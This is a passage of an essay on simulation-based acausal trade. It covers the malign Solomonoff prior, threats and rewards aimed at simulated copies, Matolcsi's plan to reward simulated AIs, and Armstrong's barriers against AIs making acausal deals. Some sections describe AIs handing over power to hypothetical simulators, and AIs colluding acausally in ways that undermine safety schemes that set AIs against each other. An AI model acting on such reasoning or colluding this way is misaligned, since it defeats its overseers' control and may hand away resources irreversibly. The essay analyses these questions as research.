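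Wei Dai explained how the simulations could get so much weight. A program that picks out the real Predictoria has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the location of the planet. One that picks out a simulated Predictoria has to specify the laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and the location of the simulation. It doesn't have to describe Adversaria's technology, which develops from the starting conditions. If the two programs are about equally long, each simulation gets as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them far outweigh it. Wyeth denied that a trillion simulations would get a trillion times the weight of one, arguing that, as with copies on a single computer, the extra bits needed to pick out each one cancel the advantage of numbers.

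Wyeth used to dismiss the argument because a predictor that was likely to be in a simulation would be right to take the simulators' wishes seriously. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that a thinking being inside the world is doing the predicting. The universal prior allows the observations to come from inside a star, so it takes extra bits to specify that they come from sensors attached to a brain or a robot. Adversaria's inhabitants want to influence only decision-makers, so the simulation hypothesis avoids most of those extra bits. If this saved 20 bits overall, the prior would favour the simulation by a factor of about a million, for no good reason. Wyeth compares the predictor to someone who is so surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock that she infers a thinking creator.

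Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. For it to be malign, Adversaria has to be simple and yet produce intelligent life fairly early, since a late date takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival manipulators. The predictor also has to be able to infer what they want.

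*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, which Matolcsi published in November 2024, makes the same argument without the universal prior. In its example, humans facing demands from aliens ask a superintelligent oracle whether their president, ten years later, will approve of having fought or of having given in. The humans would probably win a war. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle for a few moments takes little compute, so it is probably in a simulation meant to influence oracles like itself. It judges that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and that they would therefore show a satisfied president only after a surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

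Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was asking the oracle for a probability instead of an expected value, because the decision affects far more in unsimulated reality than in a simulation that takes little compute. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% confident that it is simulated, surrendering wins 1 planet from the simulators, and surrendering in unsimulated reality loses 10,000. Then surrendering is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −9 planets, even though the oracle correctly reports that surrendering will probably please the president. The compliance condition already protects against this mistake because it multiplies each credence by what is at stake. The protection fails if the simulators can offer rewards as large as what they ask for, or if the prior is wrong by a larger factor than the stakes can offset.

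### Whether experience corrects the prior in time

In the comments on his post, Wyeth argued that a causal reasoner is fairly safe from a mistaken prior, because experience should correct its view of which universe it is in. The commenter who thought that CDT agents do make acausal trades replied that no observation could correct this view, since simulations look just like reality. Wyeth answered that the agent learns as soon as the two hypotheses make different predictions, for example when a promised reward doesn't arrive. The commenter said that this might be too late, because the agent might already have built a copy of the simulator and handed over all its power.

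Suppose the odds that the agent is simulated ought to be even, but its prior makes them 1,000 to 1. Simulators offer a reward worth 1 unit for giving up something worth 100. Complying has an expected loss of 49.5 units at even odds, but an expected gain of about 0.9 at 1,000 to 1. If simulators would intervene visibly on any given day with a probability of one half, each uneventful day would halve the odds, and the agent would refuse after four such days, when the odds had fallen below 100 to 1. But if they would intervene only after the agent complied, an uneventful day before then would be equally likely whether or not the agent was simulated, so the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1 until it complied.

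Dai noticed that even frequent interventions might not help the agent learn. Simulators can end each simulation soon after they intervene and start another from a version of Predictoria that has seen nothing unusual, so many simulations always have a history that looks normal so far. Wyeth thinks a predictor would eventually learn that nobody was intervening, because moments important enough to be simple to describe become rarer over time. He concedes this could take many years.

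Another commenter defended Solomonoff induction by pointing out that its total error over all predictions cannot exceed roughly the length in bits of the best available program. A critic replied that a program containing agents with goals could predict accurately for as long as those agents liked, then make errors when they mattered. The limit does allow this, because a forecast that gives the true outcome a probability of 1% adds less than 7 bits to the total error, and one such forecast may be enough to secure an irreversible handover.

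So experience does little to protect an idealised agent with a fixed prior from handing over a large amount at once. The commenter who raised the irreversible handover didn't expect real AIs to be so rigid. He thought the earliest superintelligences would rely on heuristics and common sense, as people do, and would think through puzzles like this one before settling on a formal prior.

### Rewards and threats

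A causal reasoner treats threats like rewards, because r is only the difference between what a copy gets for complying and for refusing. r is 10 whether the simulator gives 10 units to a copy that complies or takes 10 units from one that refuses. With p = 0.5 and c = 1, complying is worth 4.5 units more than refusing in either case. Elga's Dr. Evil uses this reasoning when he surrenders to a threat.

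A UDT agent compares policies, and how a simulator treats an agent may depend on that agent's policy. The table shows each policy's value, assessed in advance, for a base copy that loses 1 by complying, with at most one simulated copy.

| What the simulator does | Policy of complying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 10 to a copy that complies | 9 | 0 |
| Takes 10 from a copy that refuses, but simulates only agents that she expects to give in | −1 | 0 |
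| Takes 10 from a copy that refuses, and simulates agents of every kind | −1 | −10 |

Defenders of UDT and related theories say that an agent should refuse threats because, as the middle row shows, nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in. But as the last row shows, UDT also recommends giving in if the simulator makes and carries out her threats whatever the agent's policy is.

CDT doesn't always require the agent to give in. Suppose the agent knows that the simulator predicts well and simulates only agents that will give in. If the agent is confident that it will refuse, it can infer that it is probably not in a simulation, so refusing is better. If it expects to give in, it has to take the possibility of punishment seriously, so giving in is better. Both policies are ratifiable, as cooperation and defection were for Dorothea, and CDT does not determine which one the agent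 should expect to follow.

A commenter on Wyeth's post applied the case for refusing threats to the malign prior. He argued that simulators will imitate an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it, so an agent that would ignore them should give almost no probability to their existence. His opponent answered that any decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that the model comes from the prior. On this view, a malign hypothesis is, to the agent, just a belief about how the world is, and an agent can't decide to ignore its beliefs because it suspects them. Both are partly right, because a policy of refusal can discourage simulators who predict it accurately, but it doesn't help an agent that is wrong about who is simulating it or how they would respond.

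Threats have practical advantages over rewards for a simulator. In the example with two rivals, the one who rewards refusal with 8 units could instead punish compliance by 8. The sum would still be −0.1, so the agent would refuse and she would never have to carry out the punishment. The other simulator has to give 10 units to every copy that complies. Wyeth adds that threats may stay credible for longer. An agent that always does what a simulator wants soon finds out if promised rewards don't arrive, but never finds out whether threatened punishments were real.

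Matolcsi rules out threats in his proposal. He wants every AI to be better off for having been simulated, partly on moral grounds and partly so that AIs that refuse threats won't refuse his offer. Habryka warned that older superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't threatening the AIs and mostly wasn't fooling them, since they would gain from the deal. A causal reasoner would respond to his offer even if it were a threat, so these precautions matter only if the AI reasons differently or if others may retaliate.

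### Where the fault lies

Greenblatt warned that an AI that let simulations sway it might "get mugged for all their stuff". Whether this is an objection to CDT depends on how the mugging works.

A base copy that gives up a planet and receives nothing has not necessarily been exploited. If its credences were reasonable and the simulators do give the rewards they offer, it made a good bet and lost, like someone who buys insurance and never needs it. A risk-neutral thirder who follows CDT accepts such offers of reward in the same cases as a follower of UDT, so neither theory is easier to exploit here.

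A mistaken prior harms followers of both causal decision theory and UDT, so switching between the theories would not correct the error. In the example with odds of 1,000 to 1, a follower of UDT gives the simulators' world 1,000 times the weight of its own and calculates 1,000 × 1 − 1 × 100 = 900, so it also gives up something worth 100 units for a reward of 1. The commenter in the 2025 exchange said that the causal reasoner assigns too much probability to the simulations and that the updateless reasoner places too much value on the offer.

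Threats are a stronger objection to CDT, which permits an agent to give in to a simulator who would have left a stubborn agent alone. A causal reasoner who foresees this has a reason to make itself stubborn before the simulator studies it, because the change would cause her to leave it alone. It has no such reason if she is somewhere it cannot affect and predicts it without receiving any information from it. But if she might be simulating it while it decides whether to change, changing could still cause her to give up the threat.

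Despite these problems, the argument for simulation-based trade still explains what would motivate a causal reasoner, since an agent can be exploited through simulations only if simulated rewards and punishments give it reasons to act. But a simulator deciding whether to run and reward copies has to allow for rivals who want the agent to do something else. Suppose she has evidential reasons to take part, gains 10 units of value if the base copy complies, and loses 2 by running and rewarding the copies. Without rivals, she expects a net gain of 8. If rivals reduce the chance that the agent does what she wants to 15%, she expects a net loss of 0.5 and does better not to make the offer.

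## Whether simulation-based trade is acausal trade

People who agree about what a simulator and a causal reasoner would do can still disagree about whether to call the result acausal trade. This disagreement is partly about words, but calling simulation-based trade "acausal trade" can also give readers some wrong ideas about who can take part and why.

### Reasons for using the name

Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* gave no argument for counting simulation-based trade under CDT as acausal trade. Davidson was trying to show that such trade would happen whichever decision theory powerful agents followed. For that purpose, it matters whether agents end up helping parties they can't reach, but their motives may not matter much.

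Matolcsi thought his plan to reward simulated AIs was basically the same as acausal trade. He thought it was what people had in mind when they said that worlds where humans keep control of AI could trade with worlds where they lose it. He still preferred to talk about simulations, because he found it easy to get confused about acausal trade. For example, Soares's objection that survivors couldn't know what an AI in another branch wanted doesn't apply to a simulator, because she can watch her simulated AI and give it planets to use as it likes. Matolcsi thought the objection failed for acausal trade as well, since humans who sampled possible AIs at random would reward AIs with each goal about as often as that goal occurred. But this took him longer to see, and he was less sure of it. He liked the language of trade because it made clear that saving the Earth in one world means giving up planets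 in another.

He complicates this position in the comments, where he says he wanted to run actual simulations, rather than just predict what AIs would do, so that AIs less interested in acausal trade would still enter into "the equivalent of an acausal trade". The outcome would be the same, but these AIs would take part for a different reason.

The commenter on Wyeth's post also had outcomes in mind. He thought aliens could run enough simulations to have the same effect on a CDT agent as an ordinary acausal offer would have on a UDT agent. He said using simulations this way was probably the simplest type of acausal trade, and the only type open to a CDT agent.

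The name seems to support this usage. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes two players in a prisoner's dilemma who negotiate using perfect models of each other's brains. The essay explains that people call this acausal trade because "no information left your room". On this account, the name refers to the lack of contact, not to anyone's motive. Simulation-based trade would qualify because the base copy never sends the simulator anything.

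However, simulation serves a different purpose in that essay. Each player simulates the other to find out what the other will do, and nobody rewards the simulated player. A causal reasoner who learned this way that her opponent would cooperate would still defect, unless she thought she might be the simulated player. In simulation-based trade, the simulator rewards the copy, and this reward gives the agent a causal reason to comply.

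### Reasons against

Wyeth replied to the commenter that an agent can suspect it is simulated without trading acausally with anyone. He thought the commenter was using "acausal trade" unconventionally and that this made a typical prior sound more dangerous than it was.

An analogy shows why the usage seems odd. Suppose a shop's head office sometimes sends an employee disguised as a customer to check on the service. An assistant who can't tell who is who will be polite to everyone. Ordinary customers benefit, although none of them will report on her. Her politeness needs no special theory of choice, because she believes any customer might be the disguised employee and cares what happens to her if so. A causal reasoner who complies with a simulator has the same kind of reason.

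Fox and his co-authors give Wyeth some support in their wiki entry, which calls acausal trade a special case of UDT or its relatives. If that is part of the meaning, a follower of CDT can't trade acausally. But the EA Forum's entry requires only that the agents cannot affect or communicate with each other, and that they predict each other well enough to act in ways that benefit both. Neither side can therefore settle the question by citing an accepted definition.

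The reply in Davidson's thread about "mundane trade" raises a different doubt. The reader suggested that somebody might simulate our world to calculate Shapley values, which are a way to divide the gains from cooperation. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the group over every order in which the members could join. Suppose civilisation A could produce 2 units alone, civilisation B could produce 4, and together they could produce 12. A adds 2 if it joins first and 12 − 4 = 8 if it joins second, so its share is 5. B adds 4 if it joins first and 12 − 2 = 10 if it joins second, so its share is 7. Simulated histories might help them estimate what each could have produced alone.

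In that case, the trade is between civilisations that can talk to each other, and the simulated people are only a source of data. The market for information that Davidson described would work the same way. When a reader asked how anyone could buy information from another universe, the answer was that the sellers would be neighbours who ran different simulations. So even if somebody is simulating us in order to trade, we need not be a party to the trade.

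### Four criteria

The two sides are relying on different features of acausal trade. Four of them are worth separating:

- The parties have no causal link. In simulation-based trade, the parties in question are the simulator and the base copy.
- Somebody has a non-causal reason for acting, meaning that she acts because of what her choice indicates or because of the policy it belongs to, and not because of what it brings about.
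- Both parties benefit.
- Each party acts as it does because of what it predicts the other will do.

The table applies them to six arrangements. The twins reason evidentially, and the agent in every other row follows CDT. The simulators who offer rewards or make threats follow EDT or UDT. In the one-sided test, a simulator likes to see kindness rewarded, so she rewards copies that treat weaker beings kindly, and she doesn't care what any base copy does.

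| Arrangement | No causal link | Non-causal reason | Both benefit | Each acts on a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation between distant twins | Yes | Both twins | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem by simulation | No | No | The story gives the predictor no benefit | Yes |
| Rewarded simulation | Yes | Simulator only | Depends on what the base copy values | Yes |
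| One-sided test | Yes | No | No | Agent only |
| Threat | Yes | Simulator only | No | Yes |

Only the distant twins meet all four. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a similar case, a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code, to introduce cooperation between civilisations in disconnected parts of the universe. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) notes that two evidential reasoners could cooperate in such a situation if they thought they were likely to reach the same decision, but that cooperating with followers of CDT would be foolish because they wouldn't cooperate in return.

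The twins' histories may be connected, for example by a shared programmer, so "no causal link" has to mean only that neither twin can affect the other.

Ordinary trade also involves prediction, so prediction doesn't distinguish acausal trade from it. A person puts a coin in a vending machine because she expects to get a drink, and the owner installed the machine because he expected people to buy drinks. The simulator in the one-sided test doesn't need to predict anything, because she sees what each copy does and rewards it for that.

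In Newcomb's problem, the predictor affects the base copy by filling a real box that the base copy will open. Neal can therefore recommend taking one box on causal grounds without saying anything about parties that cannot affect each other.

Whether both sides benefit from a rewarded simulation is harder to decide. Suppose that T wants resources only for itself. The base copy of T gives up 1 unit and never receives anything, while the simulator gains. Someone could reply that T made a good bet, like a homeowner who buys insurance and never claims. But the insurer would have paid her if her house had burned down, whereas the simulator was never going to reward the base copy, although the base copy didn't know this. With a selfish agent, the arrangement looks more like a trade between the simulator and T's copies, in which the base copy gives up the resources and the simulated copies receive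 the reward.

An AI that wants paperclips anywhere in unsimulated reality does better. If simulators give real planets to copies that comply, the copies will make real paperclips, which also count towards the base copy's goal. The base copy loses a planet, but reality contains more paperclips than it would have if nobody had made the offer. Both sides get more of what they want, as T and S did in the toy example of acausal trade. Matolcsi's main example is a paperclip maximiser of this kind, which may be why the two kinds of trade seemed so similar to him.

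The EA Forum's definition uses every criterion except the one about non-causal reasons. A rewarded simulation meets that definition if the agent is the paperclip maximiser, but probably not if it is the selfish T. If acausal trade also requires both sides to have non-causal reasons, neither case qualifies.

### Telling the agent that it is the base copy

We can test why an agent complies by telling it, truthfully and convincingly, that it is the base copy. A CDT agent would then stop complying, because it would lose c and gain nothing. The same news would make Neal's participant take both boxes, and it would remove an agent's reason to give in to any threat against its copies. It would not affect the distant twins, because a twin who learns that nobody is simulating her can still treat her own choice as evidence about her sister's.

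A follower of UDT might keep complying, depending on what the simulator rewards. Suppose there is one simulated copy, the reward is 10, complying sacrifices 1, and the message always reaches base copies but never simulated ones. The table shows the total gain across both copies.

| What the simulator rewards | Policy of complying even when told | Policy of complying only when not told |
|---|---|---|
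| Any copy that complies | 9 | 10 |
| A copy only if she predicts that the agent would also comply when told | 9 | 0 |

In the top row, the agent can collect the reward in the simulation and keep its world outside, so UDT also recommends stopping. In the bottom row, UDT recommends handing over the world even after the message. A simulator who knows that base copies can discover that they are base copies has to use the stricter rule, because under the looser one she gains nothing from agents that stop. Under the stricter rule, an evidential reasoner who wants paperclips anywhere may also continue, because its compliance is evidence that the simulator predicted that compliance and is making paperclips.

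Armstrong doubts that an agent should continue if it first considers the deal after learning the facts. His example is an agent that has never thought about counterfactual mugging until the predictor announces that the coin came up tails. He says there may be philosophical arguments for paying, but the agent doesn't profit from it. He also considers a version in which the payment depends on the product of 17 and 19 instead of a coin. An agent could commit to paying while it is unsure of the answer, but Armstrong thinks it should do the multiplication first. However, he accepts that an agent that thinks about such deals early enough will usually want to change itself into one that pays. Whether or not he is right about the late case, the test still shows a difference in motive, because the message removes a causal reasoner's only reason to comply but may not remove an updateless reasoner's.

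The message has to arrive before the agent binds itself. The AI in Matolcsi's plan rewrites its own code while it is still uncertain whether it is in a simulation. If it spares humanity after it finds out, it does so because of that code, so we can't infer which decision theory it used when it made the change.

The test also applies to the simulator. If she pays because she thinks someone may be testing her, she stops once she learns that nobody is simulating her, but if she pays because she follows EDT or UDT, she can still have reason to set up the payments. In Kovarik and colleagues' recursive joint simulation, both sides would stop cooperating, because each cooperates only while it thinks it is probably simulated.

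### Armstrong's barrier to acausal trade

Another test comes from an attempt to build AIs that don't trade acausally. Some safety proposals rely on AIs working against each other, and acausal deals between them could undermine this. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong proposes changing what the AIs want so that they gain nothing from such deals.

His example has two AIs that can't affect each other. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can cooperate by making 10 of the items the other wants, or defect by making one of the items it wants. They are identical apart from their goals and locations, and they use decision theories under which identical agents should expect to make the same choice. Each therefore expects to get 10 of the items it wants if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

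Armstrong then supposes that some event X, which is almost certain to happen, switches Clippy on. Let p be the number of paperclips. He replaces Clippy's goal of maximising p with the goal of maximising

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X)

The last term is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy is never switched on. He makes the same change to Stapley's goal. If the two AIs cooperate, Stapley makes 10 paperclips whether or not Clippy is running, because it cannot check whether Clippy is running. Those 10 paperclips cancel out, so p′ is about 0. If both defect, Clippy makes one paperclip that would not otherwise exist, so p′ is 1. With these changed goals, both AIs defect.

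| Clippy's situation | Paperclips | Paperclips if Clippy is never switched on | Value of p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy and Stapley cooperate | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy and Stapley defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A simulator rewards Clippy for complying | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The bottom row shows why the barrier fails against simulators. If Clippy is a simulated copy, X is an event inside the simulation. If X had not occurred, Clippy would not have complied and the simulator would not have made the 10 paperclips, so those paperclips do not cancel out. Clippy affects the simulator causally and takes her wishes into account. If Clippy assigns a probability of 0.5 to being simulated, and the base copy would lose one paperclip by complying, its expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 paperclips, the same as without the barrier.

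The barrier thus removes whatever an agent would have received even if it had never run. That includes everything Clippy gets from its deal with Stapley, but not what a simulated copy gets for its own act. One reader asked whether adding the barrier simply makes an agent behave like a follower of CDT. The reply was that CDT is unstable, since its followers may end up with another theory, whereas designers could add the barrier to a stable theory. Both approaches still leave the agent open to rewards from simulators.

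Blocking simulators requires a different change. Armstrong suggests that the AI should multiply the value of each possible world by a measure of how realistic that world is, which would be low for worlds that are clearly simulated. In the example, Clippy stops complying if this measure is below 0.1, because the reward of 10 is then worth less than the paperclip it might lose. However, the AI will then act badly if it really is in a simulation. This change doesn't affect Clippy's deal with Stapley, since neither AI relies on being simulated. A designer who wants to prevent both kinds of trade therefore needs both safeguards, which is a practical reason to distinguish between them. Armstrong nevertheless wrote that an agent that acts on its uncertainty about being simulated is "in effect doing a form of acausal trade".

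The barrier would also fail if Stapley could find out whether Clippy was running and made paperclips only if it was. There would then be no paperclips without X, p′ would be 10 if both cooperated, and they would cooperate again.

Something similar may explain a distinction in Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019), which compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself in the next room with one against a copy in the next universe. Armstrong said that his barrier works between universes but fails between rooms, where the players can interact after they have chosen. Presumably it fails because a neighbour can eventually discover whether you were ever switched on, and act accordingly. Armstrong reserved the term "fully" acausal for cases in which the agents never interact, even after choosing.

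One reader of the post replied that the prospect of real interaction dominates the next-room case, so it mostly isn't acausal. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought the underlying phenomenon was exactly the same in both cases and preferred to call the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", though he described this as a minor quibble about terminology.

The simulator and the base copy never interact, so their relationship is fully acausal in Armstrong's sense. His term does not fit the arrangement as a whole, because the simulator constantly interacts with the copies she simulates, and the agent's causal reason to comply comes entirely from the possibility that it is one of them.

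### An acausal link with a causal reason

These tests suggest a compromise in which the link between the two worlds is acausal but the agent's reason for complying is causal. The commenter on Wyeth's post had something like this in mind when he distinguished influencing others acausally from being influenced by them.

*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the two sides in more detail. The distant superintelligence uses a "logical" decision theory, so it treats its choice as correlated with any sufficiently good model of that choice, wherever that model is. If an AI on Earth tries to work out what distant superintelligences do, the superintelligence may reason as though it can control the answer, which gives it a reason to simulate many copies of the AI. The AI on Earth does not need a logical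 decision theory. It only has to ask what is probably causing its experiences, conclude that a simulator may be, and act on that belief.

This description fits an offer that an evidential or updateless simulator makes to a causal agent, and it explains why each side in the dispute is partly right. But it doesn't fit every simulation-based trade. A simulator can have causal reasons to deliver what she offered, such as when she might be in a test herself or when people who shared a past with the agent bound her in advance. In those cases neither party has a non-causal reason to trade, and the trade is acausal only in that the simulator and the base copy can't affect each other.

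The word "link" can also give the wrong idea of what happens in the base copy's world. Arbital points out that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of distant superintelligences. Nothing the superintelligences themselves do reaches the base copy. If the model is accurate, the AI complies when simulators keep their side of the trade and refuses when they don't, and the link is only this correlation. If the model is wrong, the AI may give up a planet for simulators who don't exist. Arbital adds that a superintelligence would prefer to be believed without running any copies. The agent would have the same causal reason to comply in all these cases, but it would have a trading partner only if someone was actually keeping the other side of the trade.

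The compromise doesn't settle whether "trade" is the right word. It applies equally to a simulator who tortures copies that refuse, and Arbital's title refers to coercion. If a simulator uses threats, "acausal influence" is more accurate.

### What depends on the name

The choice of name can mislead people about how many agents could take part. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of powerful agents follow CDT and 40% follow EDT or UDT, that all of them can simulate each other, and that nobody has a special motive such as a love of justice. If one draws pairs of these agents at random, they fall into three groups:

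| Pair | Share of pairs | Trade without simulation | Simulation-based trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither follows CDT | 16% | Possible | Possible |
| One follows CDT | 48% | Not possible | Possible if the other runs the simulation |
| Both follow CDT | 36% | Not possible | Neither has reason to start |

With simulations, trade is possible in up to 64% of pairs. In three quarters of those pairs, one party can take part only as the agent, and the other has to run and pay the copies. Someone who thinks CDT rules out every such exchange will expect trade in at most 16% of pairs, while someone who hears that CDT allows acausal trade may expect it in all of them.

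The same division affects how much uncertainty about decision theory matters. CDT is enough for the agent's side of simulation-based trade, so the doubts of Davidson's sceptic have little force there. They still apply to a simulator whose only reason to reward the agent is evidential or updateless.

Large-scale cooperation also depends on agents' reasons for cooperating. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers agents in many universes who each pursue a mixture of everyone's goals. They don't have to simulate each other, because each agent takes its own cooperation as evidence that others cooperate. Agents who follow CDT would contribute nothing to this arrangement. Others could still gain something from them, but only by simulating and rewarding them, which uses resources that evidential cooperation doesn't need.

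Whether to call simulation-based trade "acausal" is a choice of words once it is clear who pays, who complies and why. When Wyeth objected to the commenter's use of "acausal trade", the commenter said he thought the phrase summed up his argument elegantly, but that he could make the argument without it.
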